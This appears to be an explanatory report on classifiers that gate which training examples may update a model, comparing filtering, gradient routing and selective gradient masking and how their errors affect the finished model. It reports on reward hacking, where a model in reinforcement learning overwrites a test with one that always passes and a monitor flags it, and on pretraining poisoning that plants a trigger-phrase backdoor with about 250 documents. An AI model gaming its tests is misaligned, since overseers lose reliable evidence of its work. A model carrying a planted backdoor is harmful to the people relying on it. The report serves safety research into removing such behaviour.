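# Asymmetric Error Costs in Classifiers That Gate Training Updates

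## What is a training-update gate?

A training-update gate, or update gate, is a classifier that determines which of a model's parameters, if any, a training example may change. Developers use update gates to keep particular knowledge or behaviour out of a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, or a habit of cheating on programming tests. Examples of the unwanted material are the target data, and everything else in the training set is ordinary data. (Most papers use the terms "forget" data and "retain" data.) An update gate can wrongly flag an ordinary example or miss a target example, and these errors damage the finished model in different ways.

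### From one example to a changed model

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a probability for every word that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with real text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models*, a toy model with a four-word vocabulary gives the word "all" a probability of 0.44 after the phrase "So long and thanks for". If the next word is "all", the model's loss at that position is the negative logarithm of 0.44, about 0.82. A probability of 0.9 would give a loss of about 0.11. The loss for a whole passage is the average over all its words.

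The next step is to find out which parameters to blame. An algorithm called backpropagation works from the loss back through the network and yields the gradient, which records for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small distance in the opposite direction:

θₖ ← θₖ − η · gₖ(x)

Here θₖ is one parameter, x is the training example, gₖ(x) is the gradient for that parameter on that example, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a batch of examples. One step changes very little, and a model's knowledge accumulates over an enormous number of steps. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter.

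An update gate puts one more factor into the formula:

θₖ ← θₖ − η · mₖ(x) · gₖ(x)

The multiplier mₖ(x) depends on the gate's verdict. If it is 1 for every parameter, training proceeds as usual. If it is 0 for every parameter, the example has no effect, as if it had been deleted from the corpus. This is data filtering. The multiplier can also be 1 for some parameters and 0 for the rest. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a general method in which flagged examples update only a chosen subset of the parameters, and the developer switches that subset off before deployment. The method applies its masks during backpropagation, so the formula above is a simplification, and the multipliers need not be 0 or 1. One experiment in the paper uses a negative learning rate, which pushes the protected parameters away from the flagged text.

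The classifier is often crude because it has to read the whole training set. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared methods ranging from matching the names of dangerous substances to asking a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The large model scored best on their test documents but cost too much to run over a pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller model for the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) first checked each document against a list of keywords. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into training, so about 92% of the pretraining corpus needed no further checks.

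### Where developers use update gates

Both of those projects aimed to remove hazardous knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web-scale text. Chen and colleagues dropped documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped text on dual-use biology, which serves both medicine and weapons. An update gate can also have more than two outcomes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, sorted risky text into virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, and gave each category its own removable module. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 possible models, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Anthropic collaborated on the work but has not used the method in any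 of its production models.

Training-update gates are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score while violating what the developer intended. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that must return both the solution to an arithmetic puzzle and the code that tests it. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes. A classifier called a monitor reads the attempts and flags the cheating it can recognise. Developers usually lower the score of a flagged attempt, but Ward and colleagues left the scores unchanged and used the monitor only to choose which parameters each attempt would update. Because the model produces its own training examples in this setting,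 the share of target data changes as the model changes.

Update gates also serve the older task of selecting clean or useful data, where the unwanted examples may be photographs with the wrong label or web pages too poor to be worth learning from. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) surveys detectors that look for wrong labels. Researchers often build such detectors directly into the training procedure. A quality filter commonly flags the documents to keep, so its "false positive" is a bad document that gets into training. In this report, the positive class is always the data to be kept out, so the same error is a false negative.

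### How an update gate differs from an output gate

Most classifiers the public encounters in AI products are output gates, which allow or block what a finished model receives or produces without changing its parameters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used an output gate that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic knowingly made the gate this broad because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

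The repair took about two months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a similar loosening for cybersecurity, with roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. Neither change required a new Fable 5, since the safeguards are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) even describes the two products as the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

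An output gate's mistake therefore affects one response. It can still be serious, since nobody can take back a dangerous answer once a user has read it. But the developer can correct the classifier and use the corrected version for later requests.

Even among output gates, the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag there only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. During a month of real traffic, the full system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries.

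Output gates leave dangerous knowledge in the model. As Anthropic acknowledges, refusal training and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs, but a determined attacker may get around them and reach what the model knows. An update gate tries to keep that knowledge out of the model, but its errors last as long as its successes. If a developer finishes training and then learns that the gate missed a thousand target documents, correcting the classifier won't change the model, which has already learned from them. The clean remedy is to correct the classifier and train again, which for a large model means paying for pretraining twice. Cloud and colleagues treat retraining from scratch without the target data as the gold standard for removal.

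Some remedies take less compute than retraining, but their record is poor. Chen and colleagues note that methods for removing knowledge after training can struggle to eliminate harmful content without impairing other abilities, and Cloud and colleagues cite work in which further training on a tiny number of examples restored the removed abilities. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging about diagnosis. In image and language models that had learned from wrongly labelled examples, the gradients of individual examples could still be used to identify the wrong labels. Removing those examples raised test accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, but this required a second round of training. If the developer has published the weights, even retraining cannot fix the copies that other people have already downloaded, a problem central to O'Brien and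 colleagues' case for filtering.

### Counting the errors

The trade-off between the two errors is easier to see with an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are target data and 990,000 are ordinary. The base rate, which is the share of documents that are target data, is 1%.

The classifier gives every document a score, and the gate flags each document whose score exceeds a threshold. Four outcomes are possible. A flagged target document is a hit, or true positive. An unflagged target document is a miss, or false negative. A flagged ordinary document is a false alarm, or false positive, and an unflagged ordinary document is a true negative. Hockenmaier, in lecture slides for a course at the University of Illinois, gives the standard formulas for the two most common summaries:

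- Precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of flagged documents that really are target data.
- Recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses), the share of target data that the gate flags.

The false positive rate is the share of *ordinary* documents that the gate flags. People easily confuse it with the share of flagged documents that are ordinary, which is 1 minus precision and can be far larger.

Setting A uses a low threshold and flags freely. Setting B uses a high threshold and flags only documents with very high scores.

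| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hits | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Misses | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 19,800 | 990 |
| All flagged documents | 28,800 | 6,990 |
| Precision | 31% | 86% |

A false positive rate of 2% sounds low, yet more than two thirds of what setting A flags is ordinary. The base rate is responsible. Ordinary documents outnumber target documents by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of them still exceeds the whole of the target data. With base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f, the relation is:

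precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half the corpus were target data, the same classifier at the same threshold would reach a precision of about 98%. A developer who measures precision on a test set balanced this way will therefore get a much higher figure than on the real corpus. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the share of target data, as long as the mix of documents within each class stays the same.

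Accuracy, the share of documents that the gate classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. Setting A scores 97.9% and setting B scores 99.5%, but a gate that flagged nothing would score 99.0%, higher than setting A, while letting every target document into training.

Real gates have deliberately operated near setting A. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter to keep false negatives low, and their stronger filter, which used only the keyword list, removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the precision of the O'Brien project's biology classifier at 44%, at a recall of 98%. They think that with imperfect labels, a developer must either keep some dangerous content or discard useful data.

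The invented corpus quantifies that dilemma. Moving from setting B to setting A catches 3,000 more target documents and flags 18,810 more ordinary ones, a little over six for each additional hit. Under setting A, about one in 970 of the unflagged documents is target data; under setting B, it is about one in 250. These counts alone don't settle which setting is the better gate. They treat all documents as equal, though a single detailed laboratory protocol may teach a model more than a hundred news stories about the same pathogen. They also leave out what the gate does with the documents it flags, and losing six ordinary documents entirely is different from letting the model partly learn from them.

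## What does one wrong decision do to the model?

A wrong verdict affects the model only through the training step that follows it, so the damage depends on which parameters that step changes. Gradient routing divides a model into removable parameters, which the developer switches off before deployment (a step known as ablation), and kept parameters. With K for the kept parameters and R for the removable ones, the gated update splits in two:

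K ← K − η · a(x) · ∂L(x)/∂K

R ← R − η · b(x) · ∂L(x)/∂R

L(x) is the loss on example x, η is again the learning rate, and the gate's decision sets the multipliers a and b. Ordinary training has a = b = 1. For a flagged example, data filtering sets a = 0, and gradient routing sets a = 0 and b = 1.

Only K survives ablation. In a simplified training run with one example per step and a constant learning rate, its final value is:

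final K = starting K − η · Σ a(xₜ) · ∂L(xₜ)/∂K

The sum runs over all training steps t. A false positive gives an ordinary example the multiplier meant for flagged data, and a false negative leaves a target example's multiplier at 1. The gradient at each step depends on everything the model has learned so far, including in its removable parameters. A wrong decision can therefore also change what the model learns from later examples, even when the gate classifies those examples correctly.

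### What the gate does with a flagged example

The simplest action is to drop the document, as Chen and colleagues did with text about weapons. A false positive then removes one ordinary document from training. This usually does little harm, because large corpora are repetitive and the developer can use the training step on other text. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of Wikipedia, they trained the filtered models on other articles for as many steps as the unfiltered one, and the filtered models ended up slightly better on general topics. The harm is greater when the lost documents cluster in one field. A stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science left the model much worse at those subjects.

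A false negative under filtering has a multiplier of 1, and the model has no removable parameters to absorb any of what it learns from the missed document. It therefore learns from that document just as a model trained without filtering would.

A gate can also work on single tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. One reason to filter tokens is that models learn from short passages. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through its mostly English training documents. A document filter would have to discard a whole English document to remove one French phrase.

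The loss on a document is a sum of terms, one for each token the model has to predict. Rathi and Radford's first method, loss masking, deletes the terms for flagged tokens. The model still uses those tokens as context, so the loss on later, unflagged tokens can shape how it represents the flagged ones, and it might learn some target knowledge that way. Their second method also replaces each flagged token with a "hidden" marker. This prevents the model from learning through context, but a false positive now damages the context for nearby tokens as well as deleting a loss term.

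Wrongly filtering out a token discards much less training data than wrongly filtering out a whole document. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models at a range of filtering thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering did.

Routing makes a false negative less harmful than filtering does. A missed target example updates both groups of parameters, but if the removable group already encodes the subject, it may store much of what the model learns from the example. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption. However, routing can make a false positive more harmful than filtering does.

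A model with two parameters, K and R, shows why. Suppose it predicts K + R for a fact whose correct value is 1, with loss ½(K + R − 1)². The gradient for each parameter is the prediction error, K + R − 1. Both parameters start at 0, and the fact is an ordinary one that the deployed model should know.

If the gate wrongly flags the first examples of this fact, routing trains only R, which rises towards 1. When the gate correctly leaves later examples unflagged, the error is already near 0, so K learns almost nothing from them. Ablation then sets R to 0, and the deployed model predicts close to 0. Under filtering, the wrongly flagged examples would have changed nothing, and the later ones would have brought K up to 1. Filtering therefore loses only the flagged examples, while routing can also lose much of the value of examples the gate judged correctly.

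Real models are less extreme, because the removable part is small and much ordinary knowledge recurs in many forms. Still, Ward and colleagues suggest that one reason their routed models sometimes did worse at the intended task is that useful skills may have formed in the removable parameters and were lost when those parameters were removed. Cloud and colleagues also found that performance on ordinary stories fell in proportion to the amount of data they routed. The routed stories were all target data, but a story about a forest also teaches a lot of ordinary English, so even a correct flag diverts some ordinary knowledge.

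False positives may also degrade the removable parameters, which matters if the developer wants to switch them on for vetted users. Roland and colleagues ran into a similar problem by accident. Their training code summed gradients over several small batches before each step, which mixed gradients from general text into the specialist modules. They measured performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss. In a 200-million-parameter model, keeping the gradients separate raised the ratio on specialist subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 with the relevant module on. They attribute the lower ratio to dilution, since general text outnumbered specialist text by about 100 to 1. Dilution can only be part of the explanation, because the same code change raised an ordinary model's ratio from 0.76 to 1.00.

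The harshest action is to set *a* below zero, which pushes the model the opposite way. In an experiment with children's stories, Cloud and colleagues set *a* to −0.75 in selected layers for the most characteristic target words, while the removable parameters learned those words normally. Ward and colleagues tried a version without routing as a baseline, multiplying the gradients of flagged examples by values between −1 and −4.

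A false positive trains the kept parameters to predict ordinary text worse. If the model gives the correct word a probability p, the loss pushes that word's score with a strength of 1 − p. In normal training this push weakens as p approaches 1, but a negative multiplier lowers p, which makes the push stronger. Repeated false positives can therefore destroy knowledge that the model gained from correctly judged text.

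Cloud and colleagues describe a possible "tug of war" between the two groups of parameters, with one raising the scores of routed words and the other lowering them. They worried that this alone explained why their model did badly on target stories after ablation, but preliminary measurements suggested it did not. Compared with a model that had never seen the target stories, theirs did worse on the unrouted words in those stories and better on the routed ones.

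| Action on a flagged example | a (kept) | b (removable) | Effect of a false positive | Effect of a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | 0 | none exist | The model misses one ordinary document, and another can take its place | The document trains the deployed model in full |
| Mask the loss on single tokens | 0 for those predictions | none exist | The model does not practise predicting an ordinary word, but can still read it as context | The word trains the deployed model in full |
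| Route to removable parameters | 0 | 1 | Ordinary knowledge forms in the removable parameters, and ablation deletes it | Both groups learn, and the removable parameters may absorb a large part |
| Push the opposite way | below 0 | 1, or none exist | The deployed model gets worse at ordinary text | The example teaches the kept parameters, though flagged text on the same subject may partly undo it |

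The multipliers can also take values in between. Cloud and colleagues set them according to how much more often a word appeared in target stories than in other stories. Their published weights imply a multiplier for the kept parameters of −0.75 for "tree", about 0.27 for "bird" and 0.99 for "water". Roland and colleagues instead used a fixed probability. A batch of specialist text always updated its own module, and it updated the kept parameters with a probability of 0.5 in their main experiment on dual-use text.

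On average, a probability of 0.5 halves the waste from each false positive, but it also lets half of the correctly flagged target data through to the kept parameters. Roland and colleagues saw this drawback when they varied the probability from 0 to 1 on children's stories. The compute ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on ordinary stories and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics that were meant to be removed. The labels in that experiment were accurate, so these figures measure the harm from softening but not how much it helps a gate that makes mistakes.

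### Selective Gradient Masking

The gate described so far has two possible decisions. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, has three, and each leads to a different kind of training step.

1. **Choose the removable parameters.** A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each word's representation. In their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden MLP units per block. Nearly everything else was kept.
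2. **Sort the data into three sets:** confident target data, confident ordinary data, and uncertain data.
3. **Train on confident target data.** The whole model makes its prediction and backpropagation computes every gradient. The training code then sets the gradients of the kept parameters to zero, so only the removable parameters change (a = 0, b = 1).
4. **Train on uncertain data** in the normal way, so that both groups change (a = b = 1).
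5. **Train on confident ordinary data with the removable parameters set to zero.** They contribute nothing to the prediction and receive no update (a = 1, b = 0).
6. **Ablate.** After training, set the removable parameters to zero permanently.

Step 5 trains the model in its deployed form. Ward and colleagues call such steps anchor updates. Without them, the kept parameters may come to rely on parameters that are removed before deployment. Roland and colleagues measured this effect on children's stories by varying how often they switched on a random module during training on ordinary text. At moderate rates, the ablated model had a compute ratio of about 0.93 on ordinary stories. When a module was always on, the ratio dropped to 0.79.

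The original version of gradient routing, by Cloud and colleagues, masked the gradients of *activations*, the intermediate values that a network computes on its way to a prediction. In step 3, Shilov and colleagues masked the gradients of the *parameters* instead, a difference that matters for leaks.

An MLP computes hidden values h = f(W₁u) from its input u and then outputs W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and f is a fixed function. If the error signal at the output is e, the gradient for W₂ is e·hᵀ. Backpropagation then passes W₂ᵀe back to the hidden values and uses it to compute the gradient for W₁.

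Masking activation gradients sets the signal at the kept hidden units to zero, so the weights leading *into* those units don't learn from the flagged example, as intended. But the gradient for W₂ depends only on e and h, which the mask doesn't change, so the example still updates the weights leading *out of* the kept units. Target knowledge can get into the deployed model through those weights even when the gate classifies the example correctly. The mask also removes part of the signal passed back to earlier layers, so the removable parameters there train on a distorted gradient. Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers, so flagged data could still update the others.

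SGTM avoids these problems by computing every gradient as usual and discarding the unwanted ones at the end. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison on Wikipedia, the older version finished training with losses that a model trained with a simple biology filter had reached about a fifth of the way through its run. They also tested SGTM with the outgoing weights unmasked. That model kept more ordinary ability, but the trade-off between keeping ordinary knowledge and removing biology was worse than with full masking or filtering.

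Even a correct mask can fail to reduce updates by the intended amount. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. If a multiplier shrinks the gradients, the estimate shrinks too, and the steps grow back towards their original size. Ward and colleagues addressed this by computing the estimate from the unmasked gradients.

### When target data enter the confident ordinary set

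With two kinds of data and three treatments, SGTM has six possible outcomes.

| | Treated as confident target | Treated as uncertain | Treated as confident ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target example** | Correct: only the removable parameters learn | Both groups learn, with absorption limiting the damage | Only the kept parameters learn |
| **Ordinary example** | Only the removable parameters learn, and ablation deletes the result | Both groups learn, usually at little cost | Correct: only the kept parameters learn |

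A false negative can be one of two very different errors. If a target example is placed in the uncertain set, the error is mild, because the removable parameters take part in the prediction and can absorb part of the update. If it is placed in the confident ordinary set, the error is the worst the gate can make, because the removable parameters are off and the whole update goes to parameters that the developer will deploy.

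In the two-parameter model, suppose the fact is now target knowledge, and correctly flagged examples have already brought R to 0.8 while K is still 0. If the gate puts another target example in the uncertain set, the model predicts 0.8, the error is 0.2, and K moves by 0.2η. If the gate puts it in the confident ordinary set instead, R is off, the model predicts 0, and K moves by the full η, five times as far. Once R reaches 0.98, K moves fifty times as far in the second case as in the first.

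A small amount of contamination can therefore cause much of the damage. In the invented corpus of a million documents, Setting A missed 1,000 target documents. If a developer picks a random tenth of the unflagged documents as the confident ordinary set, that set will contain about 100 of the missed documents, and the uncertain set will contain the other 900. Those 100 documents supply about 36% of the total push on K when R is 0.8, and about 85% when R is 0.98. As absorption of uncertain data improves, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the confident ordinary set.

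Every document that a filter misses trains only parameters that the developer will deploy, so the error is never mild. The same is true of any modular design that switches off the removable part for unflagged documents. Cloud and colleagues tested one such design, DEMix, which sends labelled target stories and all other stories through separate sets of MLP parameters, called experts. Unlabelled target stories trained only the kept expert. Whenever the labels were incomplete, removing the target expert made the model better at target stories, because the kept expert had learned more about them.

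Roland and colleagues provide the closest comparison on realistic text. They removed half of the labels at random and trained models of 400 million parameters. Filtering treated all unlabelled text as ordinary, as did a method that adds specialist modules to a frozen general model after the main training. Both ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to remove, so having removable modules made no difference when those modules were absent while the model read the missed data. Roland and colleagues' own method kept every module on for unlabelled text and ended at 0.60. The gap is in the direction that the two-parameter model predicts, but the methods differ in other ways too, so it does not isolate the effect of keeping the modules on.

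No experiment has yet directly varied how much target data is in SGTM's confident ordinary set. In their synthetic tests, Shilov and colleagues put every missed target example in the uncertain set and built the confident ordinary set from data they knew to be clean. In the Wikipedia test, by contrast, the "confident" ordinary set was a random 10% of the articles not labelled as biology, chosen without regard to how sure the classifier was. Some of those articles must have contained biology, yet SGTM still removed more biology than the filters did. So SGTM can tolerate some contamination, though nobody measured how much there was.

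In one supervised experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a model with far more contamination. They drew their anchor updates from a random 1% of the unflagged coding transcripts, about 44% of which contained cheating, and the finished model still did not cheat when prompted to. Even heavy contamination may have little effect when there are so few anchor updates. Ward and colleagues expect it to do more harm in reinforcement learning, since a model that earns rewards for cheating during anchor updates will produce more cheating for later updates to reinforce.

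A developer can be strict about what enters the confident ordinary set, because the set need not be large and an ordinary document left in the uncertain set still trains the kept parameters. One option is to choose documents by source, for example from collections that are very unlikely to contain the target subject, instead of randomly sampling whatever the classifier failed to flag. Choosing by classifier score should also help on average, but the target documents that get through will be those the classifier confidently misclassified, and these may well resemble one another. A hundred missed documents on the same technique could add more knowledge of the target subject to the kept parameters than a hundred missed documents on scattered topics. In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

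## Do gating errors grow or shrink as training goes on?

Gating errors can compound only if the gate's decisions depend on the model being trained. In that case, a wrong decision changes the model, and the changed model can lead to more wrong decisions. If a developer runs a fixed classifier over a corpus before pretraining, every decision is final before the first training step, so the number of errors can't grow. The effect of each error can still change, because a missed document affects a model that knows nothing about its subject more than one that already knows it.

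A simple recurrence shows when the number of errors runs away. Suppose a gate would misjudge a fraction E₀ of examples on its own, and each wrong decision in one round of training causes g more in the next:

Eₜ₊₁ = E₀ + g · Eₜ

Let E₀ be the gate's starting error rate and g the average number of new errors that each gating error causes in the next round of training. If g is below 1, the error rate settles at E₀ ÷ (1 − g). A gate that starts at 2% ends at 4% when g is 0.5 and at 20% when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, errors keep accumulating until most decisions are wrong. A fixed classifier has g = 0, so this feedback does not raise its error rate.

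### Models that choose their own training data

The clearest cases of feedback come from image classification. In pseudo-labelling, a network learns from a few labelled images, predicts labels for the rest, and then trains on its own predictions. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call it confirmation bias when the network fits its own wrong predictions. They gave a network 500 labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and tens of thousands without labels. With basic pseudo-labelling, the network got 52% of validation images wrong and grew more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on. Networks trained on the 500 labelled images alone got about 44% wrong in a slightly different set-up, so the pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good.

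Two changes broke the loop. The first was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. It makes a network less certain of its predictions, and it cut the error to 32%. Arazo and colleagues then put at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100, up from about one, and the error fell to 14%. These images work much like anchor updates, because they are treated the same way whatever the network currently predicts. With 64 of them per batch, however, the error rose to 19%.

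Other methods use the network to decide which given labels to trust. Networks usually learn correctly labelled, easy examples before they memorise wrong labels, so a large loss early in training suggests a wrong label. Dropping the examples with the largest losses therefore uses the network as a classifier to filter its own training data. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, pointed out that when a single network selects its own examples, its selection errors feed back into its training. They trained two networks with different starting weights and let each choose the small-loss examples for the other, so neither learned directly from its own selection.

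On handwritten digits with 45% of the labels swapped for those of another class, a network trained without selection reached 57% accuracy. A network that selected its own examples reached 81%, and Co-teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other, reached 88%. Feedback from its own errors lowered the self-selecting network's accuracy by about seven points here, much less than the 24 points it gained from selection. With 20% of labels wrong at random, the two selection methods were only half a point apart.

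Later tests found that selection can discard rare classes even with a second network. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested Co-teaching on photographs of skin lesions, where one of seven classes dominates. With 20% of labels wrong, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training, and then classified no images from those classes correctly. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 80% for training on every image. With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching did better, with 66% accuracy compared with 55%.

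Rare classes are hard to learn, so their correct labels produce large losses. If the gate rejects every example of a class, the network never learns it, the losses stay large, and the gate keeps rejecting it. These rejections are false positives, and both networks make them because the same images are hard for both. An update gate that relied on the language model's own loss could keep rejecting rare but ordinary subjects in the same way.

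### When errors share a direction

Reinforcement learning is a harsher test because the model produces both the examples and the labels. In one widely studied method, a model answers each mathematics problem several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one, which serves as the label. Accuracy often improves and then collapses. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on these majority labels with and without masking the wrong ones. Without masking, performance improved early and then deteriorated quickly, and the share of correct labels was already falling before the sharp decline. Masking the wrong labels stabilised training, which is good evidence that they caused the decline.

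Starting from a poor model is worse still. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition problems where nearly all its majority answers were wrong. Its answers to each problem converged until almost all agreed, while its accuracy fell to zero.

Yet wrong labels are often harmless. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines the gradients to explain why. Each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems, 256 in the paper's main run. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore affects training mostly through what it adds to the batch's summed gradient.

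If errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows with the square root of the batch size, while the useful signal grows in proportion to it. In a large batch the errors wash out. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and the ratio of the misdirected part of the update to the correct update approaches a floor:

floor = ε · (sₑ ÷ s₉) · √(ρₑ ÷ ρ₉)

Here ε is the fraction of problems with wrong labels, and sₑ and s₉ are the typical sizes of the error gradients and the correct gradients. ρₑ measures how closely the error gradients of different problems align, and the other ρ term measures the same for the correct gradients. When ρₑ is 0, the floor is 0 at any error rate.

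Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing the labels on a fixed set of responses. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels left the direction of the update intact. In expectation, flipping 30% at random shrinks the update to 40% of its original length, which slows learning. Flipping the same share systematically, by targeting the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed the direction.

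In any update gate, a classifier that misses a random 10% of target documents can have the same recall as one that misses every document in a particular style, but the second classifier's errors are much more likely to reinforce one another.

The result describes single updates, however, and training with true labels still ended ahead of training with majority labels. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how a tiny shared bias can grow over many updates. Some parameters move the answers to all problems in the same way, such as by favouring a particular number. These parameters receive training signal from every problem, whereas a parameter specific to one of N problems receives only 1/N of it. While the model is still undecided, a slight bias tips some majority votes, and those votes strengthen the bias. A larger training set slows the problem-specific learning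 that would otherwise settle each answer, which gives the shared bias more time to grow.

Ding's theory predicts collapse above a critical number of problems and only a weak, logarithmic benefit from larger batches. Simulations of the simplified model confirmed both predictions. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. The theory predicted individual transformer runs less well, partly because the couplings between problems changed during training.

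### The Kondo gate

A gate can also turn random noise into a shared error. Osband (2026), in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, introduced the Kondo gate to save computation in reinforcement learning. Backpropagation costs about twice as much as making a prediction, and many attempts teach the model little. The Kondo gate scores each attempt before backpropagation and skips those with low scores. The score, called delight, is a product:

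delight = advantage × surprisal

Advantage is how far the reward exceeded expectations, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action it took. An unlikely action that succeeds gets a high score, and any action that does worse than expected gets a negative one. On a digit-recognition task, keeping the top 3% of attempts matched the error of ordinary training while using roughly a hundredth of the backward passes.

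A gate that keeps only positive delight can fail when a bad action occasionally pays very well. In Osband's example, one slot machine always pays $1, while another pays $50 once in a hundred pulls and nothing otherwise, which averages $0.50 per pull. A model that nearly always picks the first machine has an expected reward of about $1. In a typical hundred pulls of the second machine, 99 have an advantage of −1 and one has an advantage of +49. These add up to −50, so ordinary training steers the model away from the second machine. The gate discards the 99 losses and keeps the win, so the total becomes +49 and the model learns to prefer the worse machine.

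Training doesn't correct this by itself. As the model tries the second machine less often, the surprisal of a lucky win rises, and so does its delight. Osband shows that no score computed from a single reward and the model's probabilities can distinguish luck from a real discovery. In the digit task, Osband added random noise to the reward for one of the ten guesses and tested the Kondo gate's predecessor, which weights updates by delight instead of skipping them. The predecessor collapsed once the noise was about as large as the reward, whereas ordinary training declined gradually. Osband didn't run this test on the Kondo gate, but the gate was more fragile than its predecessor when the scores themselves were noisy.

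### A few hundred documents can be enough

Pretraining with a fixed classifier has none of these loops, but the classifier's errors may still matter as the corpus grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens. Every corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger.

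The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, yet the effect was not diluted. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, where the number of poisoned examples determined success even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

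If missed target documents behaved the same way, a classifier with constant recall would give less protection as the number of target documents grew. Keeping misses to at most 250 takes 97.5% recall with 10,000 target documents and 99.975% with a million. Shilov and colleagues similarly conclude that larger models need more accurate filters, and they contrast this with gradient routing, where they measured less leakage in larger models.

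The comparison has limits. Souly and colleagues built documents that all taught one narrow association, and clean text never contained the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicted it. A classifier's misses are usually more varied, and 250 of them scattered across biology would not teach any one association as strongly. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors last through the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors can last through these stages, and that their effect grew with model size when the poisoned share of the corpus stayed fixed.

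### Absorption

Gradient routing adds a force in the opposite direction, the absorption of missed examples by the removable parameters. Cloud and colleagues propose that it works in three steps:

1. Routing some target examples to the removable parameters creates features there that are useful for a broader subject.
2. Those features take part in the model's predictions on related examples that the gate did not flag, which makes the prediction errors smaller.
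3. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the kept parameters have less reason to learn the same features.

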